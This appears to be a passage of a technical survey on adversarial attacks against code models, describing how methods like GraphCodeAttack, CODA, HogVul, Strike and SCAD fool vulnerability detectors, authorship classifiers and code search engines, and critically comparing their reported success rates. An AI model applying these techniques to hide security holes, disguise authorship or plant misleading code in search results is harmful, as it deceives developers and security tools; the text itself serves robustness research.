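The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* learns its patterns from the victim's predicted labels for a large collection of programs. The paper uses the programs on which the victims were trained, without their correct labels: 528 Python files for authorship attribution, 21,854 C functions for vulnerability detection and 90,102 pairs of Java snippets for clone detection. At one query per item, learning the patterns for clone detection would take about 90,000 queries before the first attack. The paper doesn't count these queries,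 which are in addition to the limit of 2,000 steps per attacked program. An attacker could reuse the patterns on every later program, but would first need a suitable collection and a victim that answers that many queries.

#### Finding and choosing the patterns

The attack converts each program into a syntax tree and looks for small pieces of tree, such as an `if` statement containing a comparison, that separate programs with different predicted labels. For two labels, 0 and 1, the quality of a set of patterns is

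q = − sum over patterns of ( n₀(absent) · n₁(absent) + n₀(present) · n₁(present) )

where n₀(present) is the number of programs labelled 0 that contain the pattern, and the other terms are similar. Each product counts pairs of programs, one from each class, that the pattern fails to tell apart. Suppose there are 100 programs in each class, and a pattern occurs in 80 programs labelled 1 and 10 labelled 0. It fails on 90 · 20 + 10 · 80 = 2,600 of the 10,000 pairs. A pattern that occurs in half of each class fails on 5,000 pairs, so it is less useful. For tasks with more than two classes, the attack compares each class with all the others combined.

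A decision tree then learns to predict the victim's label from the patterns in a program. The attack uses this tree to estimate which missing pattern is most likely to change the label. To choose where to insert the pattern, the attack deletes each statement in turn and measures how far the victim's probability for its predicted label falls, which requires score-based access. It puts the pattern next to the statement whose removal causes the largest fall. If the label stays the same, the attack can insert more patterns.

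A pattern specifies only the structure, so a separate version of CodeBERT has to fill in the names, values and operators. In the method above, an `if` pattern might become

`if (false && (sum > 0)) { sum = a.length; }`

The condition is always false because it starts with `false &&`, so the assignment never runs. Patterns without a condition go inside a block that never runs. A parser checks the completed code for syntax errors, and the attack tries up to five times to fill the gaps before it discards a candidate.

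Inserting dead code written by a language model usually preserves the program's behaviour because the inserted code never runs, but a syntax check can't guarantee that the program compiles. The model could use an undeclared variable, which a parser would accept but a Java or C compiler would reject. In Python, assigning to a name anywhere in a function makes it local to the whole function, even if the assignment never runs, so dead code that assigns to a global name could cause an error elsewhere in the function.

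#### Results

The baselines were ALERT and I-RW, the version of CARROT that renames variables at random.

| Task | Victim | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT I-RW | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 61.2% | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 84.1% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 77.4% | 62.0% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 79.9% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
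| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 40.1% | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 5.3% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The GraphCodeAttack abstract reports improvements of 30% over CARROT and 33% over ALERT. These gains are relative. GraphCodeAttack's average success rate was 58.0%, compared with 44.3% for CARROT and 43.5% for ALERT, so it led each by about 14 percentage points.

It did worse than both baselines on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, although DIP succeeded on 36.6% of programs for the same task and type of model. Structural edits don't necessarily work better on a model that uses structural information. DIP inserts a whole statement from an unrelated program, which may disrupt the model more than a common pattern filled in to fit the surrounding code, but neither paper tests this explanation.

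GraphCodeAttack also adds a lot of code to short functions. In the vulnerability test on CodeBERT, it inserted 56 tokens on average, and the insertions averaged 57% of the original function's length. ALERT changed about 13% of the tokens.

### CODA: borrowing from a program with another label

CODA also uses code associated with other predictions, but it chooses its changes by looking at individual programs that the attacker already has. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* gives the example of a C function that sorts an array, which CodeBERT labels "sort" with a probability of 96.52%. Another function, which checks whether a number is a palindrome, uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. CODA replaces the `for` loops in the sorting function with `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`. CodeBERT then labels the sorting function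 "palindrome" with a probability of 90.88%.

The palindrome function does something different from the sorting function, so it is not itself an adversarial example. The attack makes the sorting function resemble the palindrome function in ways that don't affect what the code does. The new names come from the reference program rather than from every possible name, so there are far fewer changes to try. CODA uses several reference programs because a single one may not contain any useful differences.

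To select the references, CODA first looks at the victim's probabilities for the original program. It takes the class with the second-highest probability, on the assumption that the prediction is most likely to move there, and finds training programs from that class that the victim classified correctly. It then narrows this set down further. Next, it applies these structural rules to reduce the differences from the references:

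- convert between `for` and `while` loops
- convert between an `if` with an `else` and a series of separate `if` statements
- rewrite arithmetic, for example by replacing `i++` with `i = i + 1`
- replace a constant with a variable that holds the same value, or the reverse

It renames variables only after this step, favouring new names that are similar in meaning to the old ones. It queries the victim model to check whether a modified program fools it, but doesn't rely on a long series of scores to guide each change.

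The rules preserve behaviour by construction, as long as the implementation checks for cases where they don't apply. For example, splitting an `if` with an `else` into two separate `if` statements is safe only if the first branch can't make the second condition true.

CODA requires score-based access and labelled training programs. Its experiments use the victim's own training data, which an outsider may not have. CODA also can't attack code summarization, because that task has no classes from which to choose a reference program.

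The paper tests CODA on 15 victim models, covering CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five classification tasks. On average, CODA found 88.05% more faults (successful adversarial examples) than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT, or about 173 faults for every 100 that ALERT found. The full set of tests took CODA 197 hours, CARROT 291 and ALERT 375. If the comparison used CARROT's gradient-guided form, CODA beat an attack with more access to the victim's internals, though CODA had the advantage of using the training data.

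### HogVul: a swarm that renames and restructures

CODA finishes its structural changes before it starts renaming. HogVul alternates between the two, so a new loop can change which names it chooses, and new names can change which structural edits it makes. HogVul attacks only vulnerability detectors and uses particle swarm optimisation.

Each candidate, or particle, is a version of the program with its own set of variable names. It keeps a record of the best version it has found, and all the particles know the best version that any of them has found. Every variable in a particle has a velocity V, which the attack updates by

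V ← ω · V + C₁ · (own best − current) + C₂ · (swarm's best − current)

The first term continues the previous movement, the second pulls the particle towards its own best names, and the third pulls it towards the best names in the swarm. A variable can't move part of the way from one name to another, so HogVul converts the velocity into a probability that the name will change:

P(change) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V))

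A velocity of 0 gives a 50% chance, while 2 gives about 88%. If one particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes` and another has done better with `total_read`, the first becomes more likely to switch to `total_read`. C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 during the search while C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so the particles explore more independently at first and gather around the best solution later. The swarm has 20 particles and runs for up to 20 iterations.

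If two iterations bring no improvement, HogVul switches to structural changes, starting from the best program so far. It can convert between `for` and `while` loops, rearrange chains of `else if`, replace `switch` with `if`, and turn a `do` loop into a `while` loop. It is more likely to choose constructions that occur often in the program, and it gives extra weight to control flow. To choose the location, it masks parts of the code to see where the victim is most sensitive. *HogVul* calls this a "masking-based gradient analysis", but it describes the attack as query-based and black-box, so "gradient" presumably refers to changes in the victim's scores.

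HogVul assumes that these rules preserve behaviour, and the paper reports no tests that compiled or ran the altered programs. At least one rule needs a condition that its description doesn't mention. To turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, HogVul moves the update `i++` to the end of the body. If the body contains a `continue` statement, the new loop can skip the update and may never finish.

#### The reported gain of 26.05%

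HogVul's abstract reports an improvement of 26.05%, but this is a difference in percentage points. It comes from a comparison with only two attacks, ALERT and DIP, on three vulnerability datasets and three victim models. HogVul's success rate averaged 87.5% over the nine tests, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP.

The paper gives HogVul's lead as 26.37 points over ALERT and 25.72 over DIP, and 26.05 is the average of the two. But its results table gives the lead over DIP as 25.27 points, so 25.72 may be a typo. With that correction, the average lead is 25.8 points, which makes little practical difference.

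The choice of baselines makes a much bigger difference. ALERT can only rename, and DIP can only insert one line. An appendix compares HogVul with newer attacks on Devign, a dataset of C functions from two open-source projects. HogVul's average lead over CODA there was about four points. SLODA, a 2025 statement-level attack, beat HogVul on CodeBERT by 91.52% to 87.79% but lost on GraphCodeBERT by 89.11% to 91.60%. SLODA's average across those two victims was slightly higher. The comparison is approximate because the figures for ITGen and GraphCodeAttack come from their original papers.

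Another appendix gives each attack the same total number of queries to use on a series of programs. With 30,000 queries, HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88.18% of them. DIP attacked 135 with a success rate of 70.74%, and ALERT attacked 76 with a success rate of 66.05%. HogVul therefore used about 69 queries per program, DIP 222 and ALERT 395. The paper also reports an average of 124 queries per successful HogVul attack, but at that rate its 384 successes would have taken about 48,000 queries. One of the figures must be wrong or based on a different definition, so the exact number of queries HogVul needs is uncertain.

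### Strike: asking a language model for rewrites

All of these structural attacks start from fixed rules, existing programs or mined patterns. Strike instead uses a large language model to rewrite the program under attack. Duan and colleagues ran OpenChat-3.5, an open model, on their own machine.

Strike divides the program into small blocks, such as a loop or a group of assignments, and makes three kinds of change in a fixed order:

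1. Insert one to four lines that look like temporary checks but have no effect. The prompt forbids the model to change existing variables, call other functions or alter the flow of control.
2. Rewrite a control structure in an equivalent form.
3. Reorder statements that don't depend on one another.

In the earlier Java method, the first step might add `boolean large = sum > 100;` after the declaration of `sum`. This line looks more like something a developer left behind than DIP's string does.

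#### From candidates to an attack

One request to the language model produces ten versions of a block. Strike removes duplicates and anything that doesn't parse, then keeps the five versions most similar to the original block according to a pre-trained code model. For reordered code, it checks that every original statement is still there and that no statement has moved ahead of another whose result it appears to need.

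Strike starts by testing three candidates on the victim. If the best one lowers the victim's score for the correct answer, Strike keeps it and adds further changes to it. After two unsuccessful batches, Strike tests fewer candidates at once. When it can't reduce the number any further, it moves on to the next kind of change, starting from the best program so far.

If none of the structural changes succeeds, Strike renames variables. It samples 256 other programs and collects the names from the 32 least similar to the one under attack. For each variable, it keeps the 30 collected names closest to its current name, so the new names come from unfamiliar code but still look plausible. It tries each variable's 30 names and applies the best single renaming, then repeats this for the remaining variables. It may keep a renaming that makes the score worse, as MHM does, but stops after two such steps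 in a row.

#### Results by task and victim

The attacked models were CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT, which generates code from left to right. Query counts are averages per attacked program.

| Task | Success: CodeBERT | Success: CodeGPT | Success: CodeT5 | Queries: CodeBERT | Queries: CodeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 42.0% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 906 | 932 |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 1,505 | 1,409 |
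| Code summarization | 90.0% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 155 | 241 |

For clone detection, Strike also made an average of 5.4 requests per program to its own language model, compared with 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarization. These requests don't count towards the query budget because they don't go to the victim, but they take computing time, or cost money if the attacker uses a commercial model. At ten versions per request, they produced about 54, 37 and 42 candidate blocks per program.

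Strike had the highest success rate in all nine tests. On vulnerability detection, it averaged 98.54%, compared with 93.32% for CODA. But the victim models classified only about 64% of the functions correctly before the attack, and a test where both methods succeed more than 90% of the time may be too easy to separate them well. Clone detection was much harder to attack because the victims started with about 96% accuracy, and Strike led CODA more clearly there, by about 11 percentage points. On summarization, Strike averaged 73.51%, ahead of ALERT at 48.44% and BeamAttack at 37.26%.

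Much of Strike's success still depends on renaming. These averages cover all three tasks:

| Victim | Full attack | Without structural changes | Without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

Strike succeeded on about 32% of programs on average with structural changes alone, 55% with renaming alone, and 69% with both. ALERT averaged roughly 43% on the same tasks and victim models, so Strike's renaming stage is stronger than ALERT even without the language model. The structural changes account for about half of the full attack's lead over ALERT, but this doesn't settle whether they make the comparison unfair.

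A newer language model doesn't always improve the attack. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, the number of queries for vulnerability detection on CodeGPT fell from 1,409 to 332, but the success rate also fell, from 98.82% to 91.54%. For summarization on CodeGPT, the success rate rose from 66.31% to 70.97%, but the attack used slightly more queries.

They also attacked two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on vulnerability detection. Against the Qwen model, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of programs with about 806 queries, while CODA succeeded on 96.18% with 1,549. Both models are small, and the Qwen model's accuracy before the attack was only 61.86%.

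#### Checking a language model's edits

A language model asked for equivalent code may not produce it. Strike therefore runs static checks on the final program and counts an attack as successful only if the program passes. It checks inserted code for assignments to existing variables, function calls and statements that change control flow, and it checks renaming for missed occurrences and name clashes.

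Rewritten control structures had the lowest pass rate, at 92.64%. Another 1.83% failed, and the checker could not decide on the remaining 5.53%. The pass rates were 98.72% for inserted code, 97.91% for reordered statements and 99.58% for renaming.

Duan and colleagues also compiled and ran the original and altered versions of about 88% of the eligible functions in the vulnerability programs, which came from Juliet, a set of test cases for security tools. They checked that vulnerable code still produced the same kind of failure and that safe code produced the same output. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the altered programs passed. When they counted only attacks that also passed this test, the success rate on these functions fell by one to two percentage points, to between 96.35% and 97.62%.

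For clone detection and summarization, the evaluation relied on static checks, similarity scores and human ratings. Twelve people with at least a master's degree in computer science compared 330 pairs of original and altered programs. They rated Strike's programs highly for naturalness and about as similar to the originals as those from ALERT and BeamAttack, while CODA's scored lower on both. The ratings measure how plausible the code looks, but a reader can easily miss a small change in behaviour.

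## Attacking through a substitute model

Most black-box attacks query the victim hundreds of times for each program. An attacker with a substitute model can search for adversarial examples on the substitute instead, using any method, including one that needs gradients. These examples are most likely to transfer to the victim when both models rely on the same features of the code. Testing each example on the victim takes only one query, but training the substitute may take thousands if the attacker uses the victim's outputs as labels.

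The survey by Yang and colleagues groups these attacks by how closely the substitute's training data match the victim's. The two models may share a dataset, use different data of the same kind, or come from different domains. The substitute-model version of Imitator used a shared dataset. To improve the chance of transfer, it collects several programs that fool the substitute and sends the victim the one on which the substitute's loss is highest.

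### SCAD: disguising an author with labels alone

Liu and colleagues designed SCAD (source code authorship disguise) to attack victim models that return only labels. It gets probabilities and gradients from its own substitute model and uses the victim model only to check the finished program.

The substitute is a small neural network that takes paths through the syntax tree as input. Each path runs from a token to another token or to the root, so the `int` in `int main()` is a different feature from the `int` in a variable declaration. The network takes counts of 10,000 paths in a program and computes a score for every author. Liu and colleagues define it as a model trained to predict the same author as the victim model for each training program. Using the victim model to label seven files from each of 1,600 programmers would take 11,200 queries, and the paper's efficiency figures don't include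 such a count.

SCAD has 37 transformation rules, ten of which overlap with Imitator's. It can turn `a < b` into `b > a`, write 48 as `0x30`, or hide a library call inside a new function. Imitator converts every loop of a given kind at once, whereas SCAD changes one place at a time.

#### How SCAD chooses an edit

A single edit changes many path counts, so SCAD scores each edit by all the paths it affects. For path i, let a(i) be the gradient of the target author's score with respect to the path's count, and let b(i) be the sum of the same gradients for all other authors. The path's contribution is

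a(i) · |b(i)| if the edit adds the path, a(i) > 0 and b(i) < 0

|a(i)| · b(i) if the edit removes the path, a(i) < 0 and b(i) > 0

and zero in every other case. A path therefore counts only if the change helps the target author and hurts the other authors overall. The edit's score is the sum of these contributions. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Path | Change | a | b | Contribution |
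|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | added | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2 | removed | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | added | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The edit scores 0.22. Adding the third path makes the target author less likely, but that path contributes zero to the score instead of a negative number, so the score can be too high for an edit with harmful side effects.

SCAD applies the edit with the highest score, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the substitute predicts the target author. It then queries the victim. If the victim's label shows the disguise has failed, SCAD keeps editing until the disguise works or it reaches a limit.

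#### Success and cost

Liu and colleagues tested SCAD on six attribution models, each trained on 1,600 programmers from Google Code Jam. They varied the overlap between the victim's and the substitute's programmers from 10% to 100%. The attack caused misclassification in more than 30% of cases in every setting, and in more than 60% when it was untargeted. It was more successful when the overlap was larger. The attacker therefore needs code by at least some of the programmers the victim was trained on. Choosing the edits carefully also mattered, since applying all the transformations to 100 programs caused misclassification in only 22.46% of cases.

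A separate comparison with Imitator shows how much less effective an attack can be when it works through a substitute. In the "scores" columns below, Imitator queried the victim directly, while SCAD trained its substitute on the victim's scores. In the "design" columns, both attacks used a substitute with the victim's features and architecture but had no access to the victim's scores.

| Attack and number of programmers | Scores, untargeted | Scores, targeted | Design, untargeted | Design, targeted |
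|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 204 | 88.79% | 71.25% | 70.75% | 47.96% |
| SCAD, 204 | 90.13% | 70.59% | 69.06% | 50.76% |
| Imitator, 1,600 | 75.34% | 55.10% | 62.40% | 40.99% |
| SCAD, 1,600 | 80.80% | 64.66% | 65.35% | 44.14% |

The victim model's scores seem to be more useful to an attacker than knowledge of its architecture. Imitator lost between 13 and 23 percentage points when it could no longer query the victim for scores. SCAD did much better with a substitute trained on the victim's scores than with one that only shared the victim's architecture.

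Once the substitute is ready, SCAD produces most disguised programs in 60 seconds or less. Against random forests, it typically made 5 to 15 edits and changed fewer than seven lines, in programs that averaged 72 lines. Against recurrent networks, it needed up to 20 edits and 16 changed lines. All the altered programs gave the same output as the originals on the contest's test inputs, but some of SCAD's rules don't preserve behavior for every input. For example, SCAD can replace `a * b` with `a * b * c/2`, where `c` is 2, and the larger intermediate result could overflow.

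### How many examples transfer

A transfer rate depends heavily on which programs go in the denominator. Suppose a test set has 200 programs and the first model classifies 160 correctly. An attack fools that model on 80 of them, and 24 of the altered programs also fool a second model. The same 24 programs give three different rates:

| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| the 80 examples that fooled the first model | 30% |
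| the 160 programs that the first model classified correctly | 15% |
| all 200 test programs | 12% |

The first rate measures how often examples that fool the first model also fool the second. The second rate also counts the programs on which the original attack failed, so it is closer to an ordinary attack success rate. It equals the success rate on the first model multiplied by the first transfer rate. All three rates require the second model to have classified the original program correctly, since otherwise its wrong answer may have nothing to do with the edit.

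Wen, Hu and colleagues measured transfer among CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on authorship attribution, clone detection, functionality classification and vulnerability detection. They call the rate among successful examples relative transfer. For absolute transfer, they divide by the number of "original test data". This table gives averages over the models and tasks for attacks that all drew their new names from a language model's suggestions, as ALERT does:

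| Search method | Success on the first model | Relative transfer | Absolute transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 37.8% | 33% | 13% |
| ALERT | 49.0% | 30% | 15% |
| RNNS | 46.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Genetic algorithm | 50.6% | 28% | 14% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives almost exactly the third. This suggests that the "original test data" may in practice be the programs the first model classified correctly, although the definition could also mean the entire test set.

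Wen and colleagues conclude from MHM's relative rate that it finds weaknesses the models share. But MHM also fools the first model less often, perhaps because it succeeds mainly on programs that are easy to attack, and attacks on such programs might transfer easily whichever method is used. MHM has no advantage in the absolute rate, since an attacker who starts with 100 programs can expect about 15 of them to fool a second model with any of the search methods.

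### Imitating a commercial model

The models in that experiment are all public. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, instead trained substitutes on the answers of a commercial model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They call this an imitation attack. It copies the victim model's behaviour rather than a programmer's style, and is unrelated to Imitator.

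They copied one skill at a time, because a model small enough to train cheaply can't reproduce everything a large language model does. The three skills were summarizing code, translating Java into C#, and writing Python from a description. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take code or descriptions from a public dataset and put them to the victim with a short instruction, such as a request to summarize the code in one sentence. Summarization took 8,000 queries, translation 10,000 and writing code 2,000.
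2. Discard summaries that are too short or too long, and code that a parser rejects.
3. Train CodeT5 or CodeBERT further on the remaining questions and answers.

Including a few worked examples in each query gave the best substitutes for summarization and translation. Training took less than five and a half hours on average on a machine with four high-end graphics processors.

For summarization, the CodeT5 substitute scored 17.72 on BLEU, higher than the victim's 12.90. The victim lost points for writing longer summaries than those in the test data, so the gap doesn't show that the substitute summarizes better. More importantly for an attacker, CodeT5 scored almost as well, at 17.25, when Li and colleagues trained it on the public dataset's summaries instead of the victim's. An attack needs a substitute that fails on the same programs as the victim, and BLEU doesn't measure this.

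#### From the copy to adversarial examples

The researchers then used a substitute to attack the code summaries of the victim, text-davinci-003. To find the tokens that mattered most, they hid each token in turn and measured how the substitute's attention scores changed. They edited the code at those tokens until the substitute's summary became wrong, then sent the altered program to the victim. In one example, the attack replaced `x` with `x*x/x` in a function that checks whether a number is a palindrome. This fooled the victim, but the replacement isn't fully equivalent because it divides by zero when `x` is 0.

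The researchers queried the victim model three times with each program, because its answers could vary, and checked the results by hand. Of the substitute's candidates, 9.5% produced a wrong summary every time, and another 4.78% did so at least once. Three existing methods caused consistent failures at rates of 0% to 1.11%. One of them, CCTest, caused none, although it supplied many of the new attack's transformations, so the substitute's guidance probably helped.

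The test was small, though, with at most 90 candidates per method, so 9.5% is only eight or nine programs. Training the summarization substitute took 8,000 queries, although an attacker could reuse it for many more programs. Li and colleagues also didn't try the attack with a substitute trained only on public summaries, so it is unclear how much the victim's answers contributed.

### Planting code in a search engine

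The August 2026 paper *Vulnerable Code Search* uses public models as substitutes without training them on the victim's answers. The search engines it attacks turn each piece of code into a vector in advance, then rank results by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The attack renames variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet to bring its vector closer to the query's.

Like DAMP, it uses gradients to estimate the effect of a new name. It works on the pieces into which the model splits each name, and it tries to raise the similarity to the query instead of the loss. If e(t) is the vector for piece t, the estimated benefit of replacing t with t′ is

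influence = (e(t′) − e(t)) · G

where G is the sum of the gradients at every position where t occurs in that name. The attack adds a bonus for pieces that resemble a word in the query:

score = influence + 0.1 · (highest value of e(q) · e(t′) over all query words q)

It preserves naming style, such as underscores or capital letters inside a name, and keeps names distinct. It runs for five rounds and keeps the version most similar to the query. The syntax tree keeps its structure, but renaming a function would break any code elsewhere that calls it.

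In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the irrelevant snippet is a Python method that writes data to a file. The attack renames the method from `write_fits` to `load_fast` and changes several variables. The snippet's similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the substitute, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger.

#### The effect on search results

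The main test measures mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If the correct snippet comes first, the query scores 1. If it comes second, the query scores 1/2, and so on. The paper averages these scores and multiplies by 100. Before the attack, the four models scored between 74 and 87 on CosQA, a set of 500 real search queries and Python snippets. The table shows how many points they lost when the attack used CodeT5+ as its substitute:

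| Victim | 50 planted snippets per query | 5 per query | 1 per query, shared collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (the substitute itself) | 72.3 | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| OASIS | 74.6 | 44.3 | 11.9 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 77.1 | 51.3 | 14.4 |
| Voyage-code-3 (closed) | 77.5 | 43.9 | not reported |

The abstract's fall of "up to 77%" comes from the first column and is a difference in percentage points. In that test, each query had its own copy of the collection, with a tenth of the snippets rewritten for that query alone. The last column represents a real search engine, which has one collection for everyone. In that test, 20 planted snippets, each targeting one of 20 queries, competed with 480 others.

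Moving the correct snippet from first place to second halves a query's score. CodeT5+'s score fell by about half in the shared collection, so planted snippets must have ranked above the correct one for most queries. The smaller losses for OASIS and Nomic-embed-code suggest that this happened for a minority of queries. On both of these models, the correct snippet remained in the top five as often as before, so a developer who looked at several results would usually still find it, though perhaps below a planted one.

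The attack was also weaker on C++. With a tenth of the snippets rewritten for each query, the three models other than CodeT5+ lost between 21 and 30 points. But the attacker doesn't have to guess the exact words of a search, because snippets made for one query gained almost as much similarity to its paraphrases as to the query itself.

Much of the transfer comes from putting words related to the query into the names. Removing the gradients lowered the average similarity gain on Nomic-embed-code only from 0.39 to 0.35, while removing the bonus for query words instead lowered it to 0.23. This may explain why the examples transfer so well between models with different vocabularies, since any search model has to connect the word "load" in a query with the same word in code.

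Training CodeT5+ further on both adversarial examples and ordinary search data protected it against examples made for the original model, which raised similarity by an average of only 0.04. But it gave little protection against an attack that used the retrained model's own gradients, which raised similarity by 0.35.

### Large language models as victims

Text-davinci-003 dates from 2022. In the other early transfer test, Wen and colleagues sent ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the authorship examples that had fooled CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The best method, a genetic algorithm with names taken from other code, had an average relative transfer rate of 42%. The paper's conclusion gives 49%, but that is the highest single result, from a genetic algorithm attacking GraphCodeBERT.

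Other methods did far worse. MHM averaged 21%, and ALERT's search, using names suggested by a language model, averaged 7%. All these rates exclude programs on which the original attack failed. If Wen and colleagues used the same 132 authorship test files as the ALERT experiments, each rate would be based on fewer than 100 programs.

*Vulnerable Code Search* has results for two more recent models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each received a detailed description and a set of candidate functions, and had to choose the function that matched. The attack used CodeT5+ to rename identifiers in two of the wrong candidates. The figures below are averages over five programming languages:

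| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original functions | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Attack without gradients | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Attack without style rules | 90.4% | 91.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points, even though the correct function was unchanged and the attack never used either model's outputs. This shows that misleading names can still cause errors in recent language models. But choosing between functions differs from classifying one program, so we can't infer from this result how often an example made on CodeBERT would change a recent model's prediction of whether code is vulnerable.

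The style rules had a large effect here, though they had little on the embedding models. Without them, the attack lowered accuracy by only about four points, perhaps because the strange names made the altered functions less convincing. Without the gradients, it still lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

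## How success, cost and quality are measured

Researchers count successes, queries and changes to the code in different ways, so two papers can report quite different results for the same attack. Some of these counting methods also favour one kind of attack over another.

### One run, several success rates

Suppose a victim model classifies 800 of 1,000 test programs correctly, and 40 of those 800 have no variable to rename. A renaming attack changes the prediction on 300 of the 800. However, 60 of the 300 altered programs are invalid, because they don't compile or no longer do the same thing. The attack's success rate could be any of these:

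| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A changed prediction, among programs first classified correctly | 300 ÷ 800 | 37.5% |
| The same, leaving out programs with nothing to rename | 300 ÷ 760 | 39.5% |
| A changed prediction on a valid program | 240 ÷ 800 | 30.0% |
| Any wrong prediction, even if it was wrong before the attack | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50.0% |

The second rate favours renaming attacks because it excludes the 40 programs they can't change. An attack that inserts code could attempt those programs, so its failures on them would count. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, by Du, Wen and colleagues, excludes misclassified programs and, for renaming attacks, programs without identifiers.

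The third rate penalises attacks that break programs. In the MHM experiments, GeneticAttack's success rate on the LSTM fell from 92.5% to 10.3% when counted this way.

The fourth rate is the victim's error rate after the attack, and 200 of the 500 successes it counts required no attack. This rate makes every attack on a weak victim look strong. Duan and colleagues attacked a version of CodeBERT that got 63.76% of its vulnerability labels right. By this measure, an attack that changed nothing would have succeeded on about 36% of the programs.

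Na and colleagues divided the number of changed predictions by the total number of programs when they tested DIP on vulnerability detection. Here, that gives 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. This matches the rate for valid examples only by coincidence, as the two rates measure different things.

On yes-or-no tasks, a single success rate can also hide a difference between the two labels. If half the programs are vulnerable, an attack that pushes every prediction towards "not vulnerable" could reach 50% without causing a false alarm. It would help someone hide a security hole, but not someone trying to flood a detector with false alarms. Duan and colleagues therefore report success rates for both directions. Against CodeBERT, Strike hid 99.23% of the vulnerable functions and caused false alarms on 98.50% of the safe ones.

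### Success when the output is text

For summarization, Du and colleagues use the same rule as Duan and colleagues and count a success only when BLEU-4 falls to 0. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, count any fall in the score of at least φ, an amount set in advance. With φ close to zero, almost any drop would be enough. These invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much the rule matters:

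| Program | Before | After | Must reach 0 | Any drop | Drop of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 8 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 20 | 18 | no | yes | no |

If any drop in score counts as a success, attacks that make small edits have an advantage, because a slight change in the summary's wording is enough. Requiring a score of 0 favours attacks that change what the summary is about, but it also makes success easy on programs like B, where the original summary barely matched the reference. Duan and colleagues exclude summaries that score 0 before any attack, because these would otherwise count as successes even if the attack did nothing.

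CodeAttack's threshold for success seems fairly lenient. Jha and Reddy report that the attack succeeded on 82.8% of PHP functions that CodeT5 summarized, while the average BLEU score fell from 20.06 to 11.06. If every success had scored 0, the other 17.2% of summaries would have had to average about 64, so many of the successes probably lowered the score only partway. On program repair, CodeAttack succeeded against CodeT5 99.36% of the time, but the quality score fell only from 61.13 to 53.21.

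A summary can also score 0 and still be correct. "Finds the maximum element of a list" shares no four-word sequence with "Returns the largest value in the array", but it could describe the same function. Some versions of BLEU smooth the score so that short texts rarely get exactly 0, which means that results under the zero rule depend on the software used.

A changed summary also may not always be a mistake. Du and colleagues cite an objection from the paper on ACCENT, a renaming attack on summarization models. If the new names differ greatly from the old ones, people may argue that the summary should differ too. A model that repeats a misleading method name has made an error, but a human reader in a hurry might make the same one. In Du and colleagues' test on CodeBERT, MHM made 61% of summaries score 0 by changing one method name or parameter, compared with 23% to 27% when it changed one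 identifier in other kinds of statement.

### Queries and running time

Researchers usually measure cost by the average number of model queries (AMQ). Duan and colleagues divide the total number of queries to the victim model by the number of programs attacked, including those on which the attack failed. Others average over successful attacks only.

Suppose an attack may use up to 1,000 queries per program. It succeeds on 60 of 100 programs after an average of 200 queries, and fails on the other 40 after using all 1,000 on each. The average is 200 queries per program if only successes count and 520 if failures count too. In total, the attack uses 52,000 queries to find 60 adversarial examples, or about 867 queries per example.

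Leaving failed attempts out of the average query count favours an attack that succeeds quickly on easy programs but uses up its allowed queries on the rest, while including them favours an attack that stops early. In the study by Du and colleagues, the StyleTransfer attack stopped after 500 versions of a program. It almost never succeeded on clone detection, so its low average of about 498 queries there mostly reflects that limit.

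Average running time (ART) includes work that query counts leave out, such as parsing programs and generating candidates. Over all the tests, StyleTransfer averaged 446 queries and 14.7 minutes, while MHM averaged 1,614 queries but only 4.4 minutes, because StyleTransfer's code rewriting took longer than MHM's variable renaming. Running times depend on the hardware, so they are comparable only when the attacks run on the same machine. Neither ART nor the query count normally includes preparation, such as training a substitute model.

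Queries can also cost money and attract attention. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running GPT-4 on every query ALERT makes against one clone-detection example would cost $18, assuming 2,000 queries of 300 tokens each at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens.

### How much the code has changed

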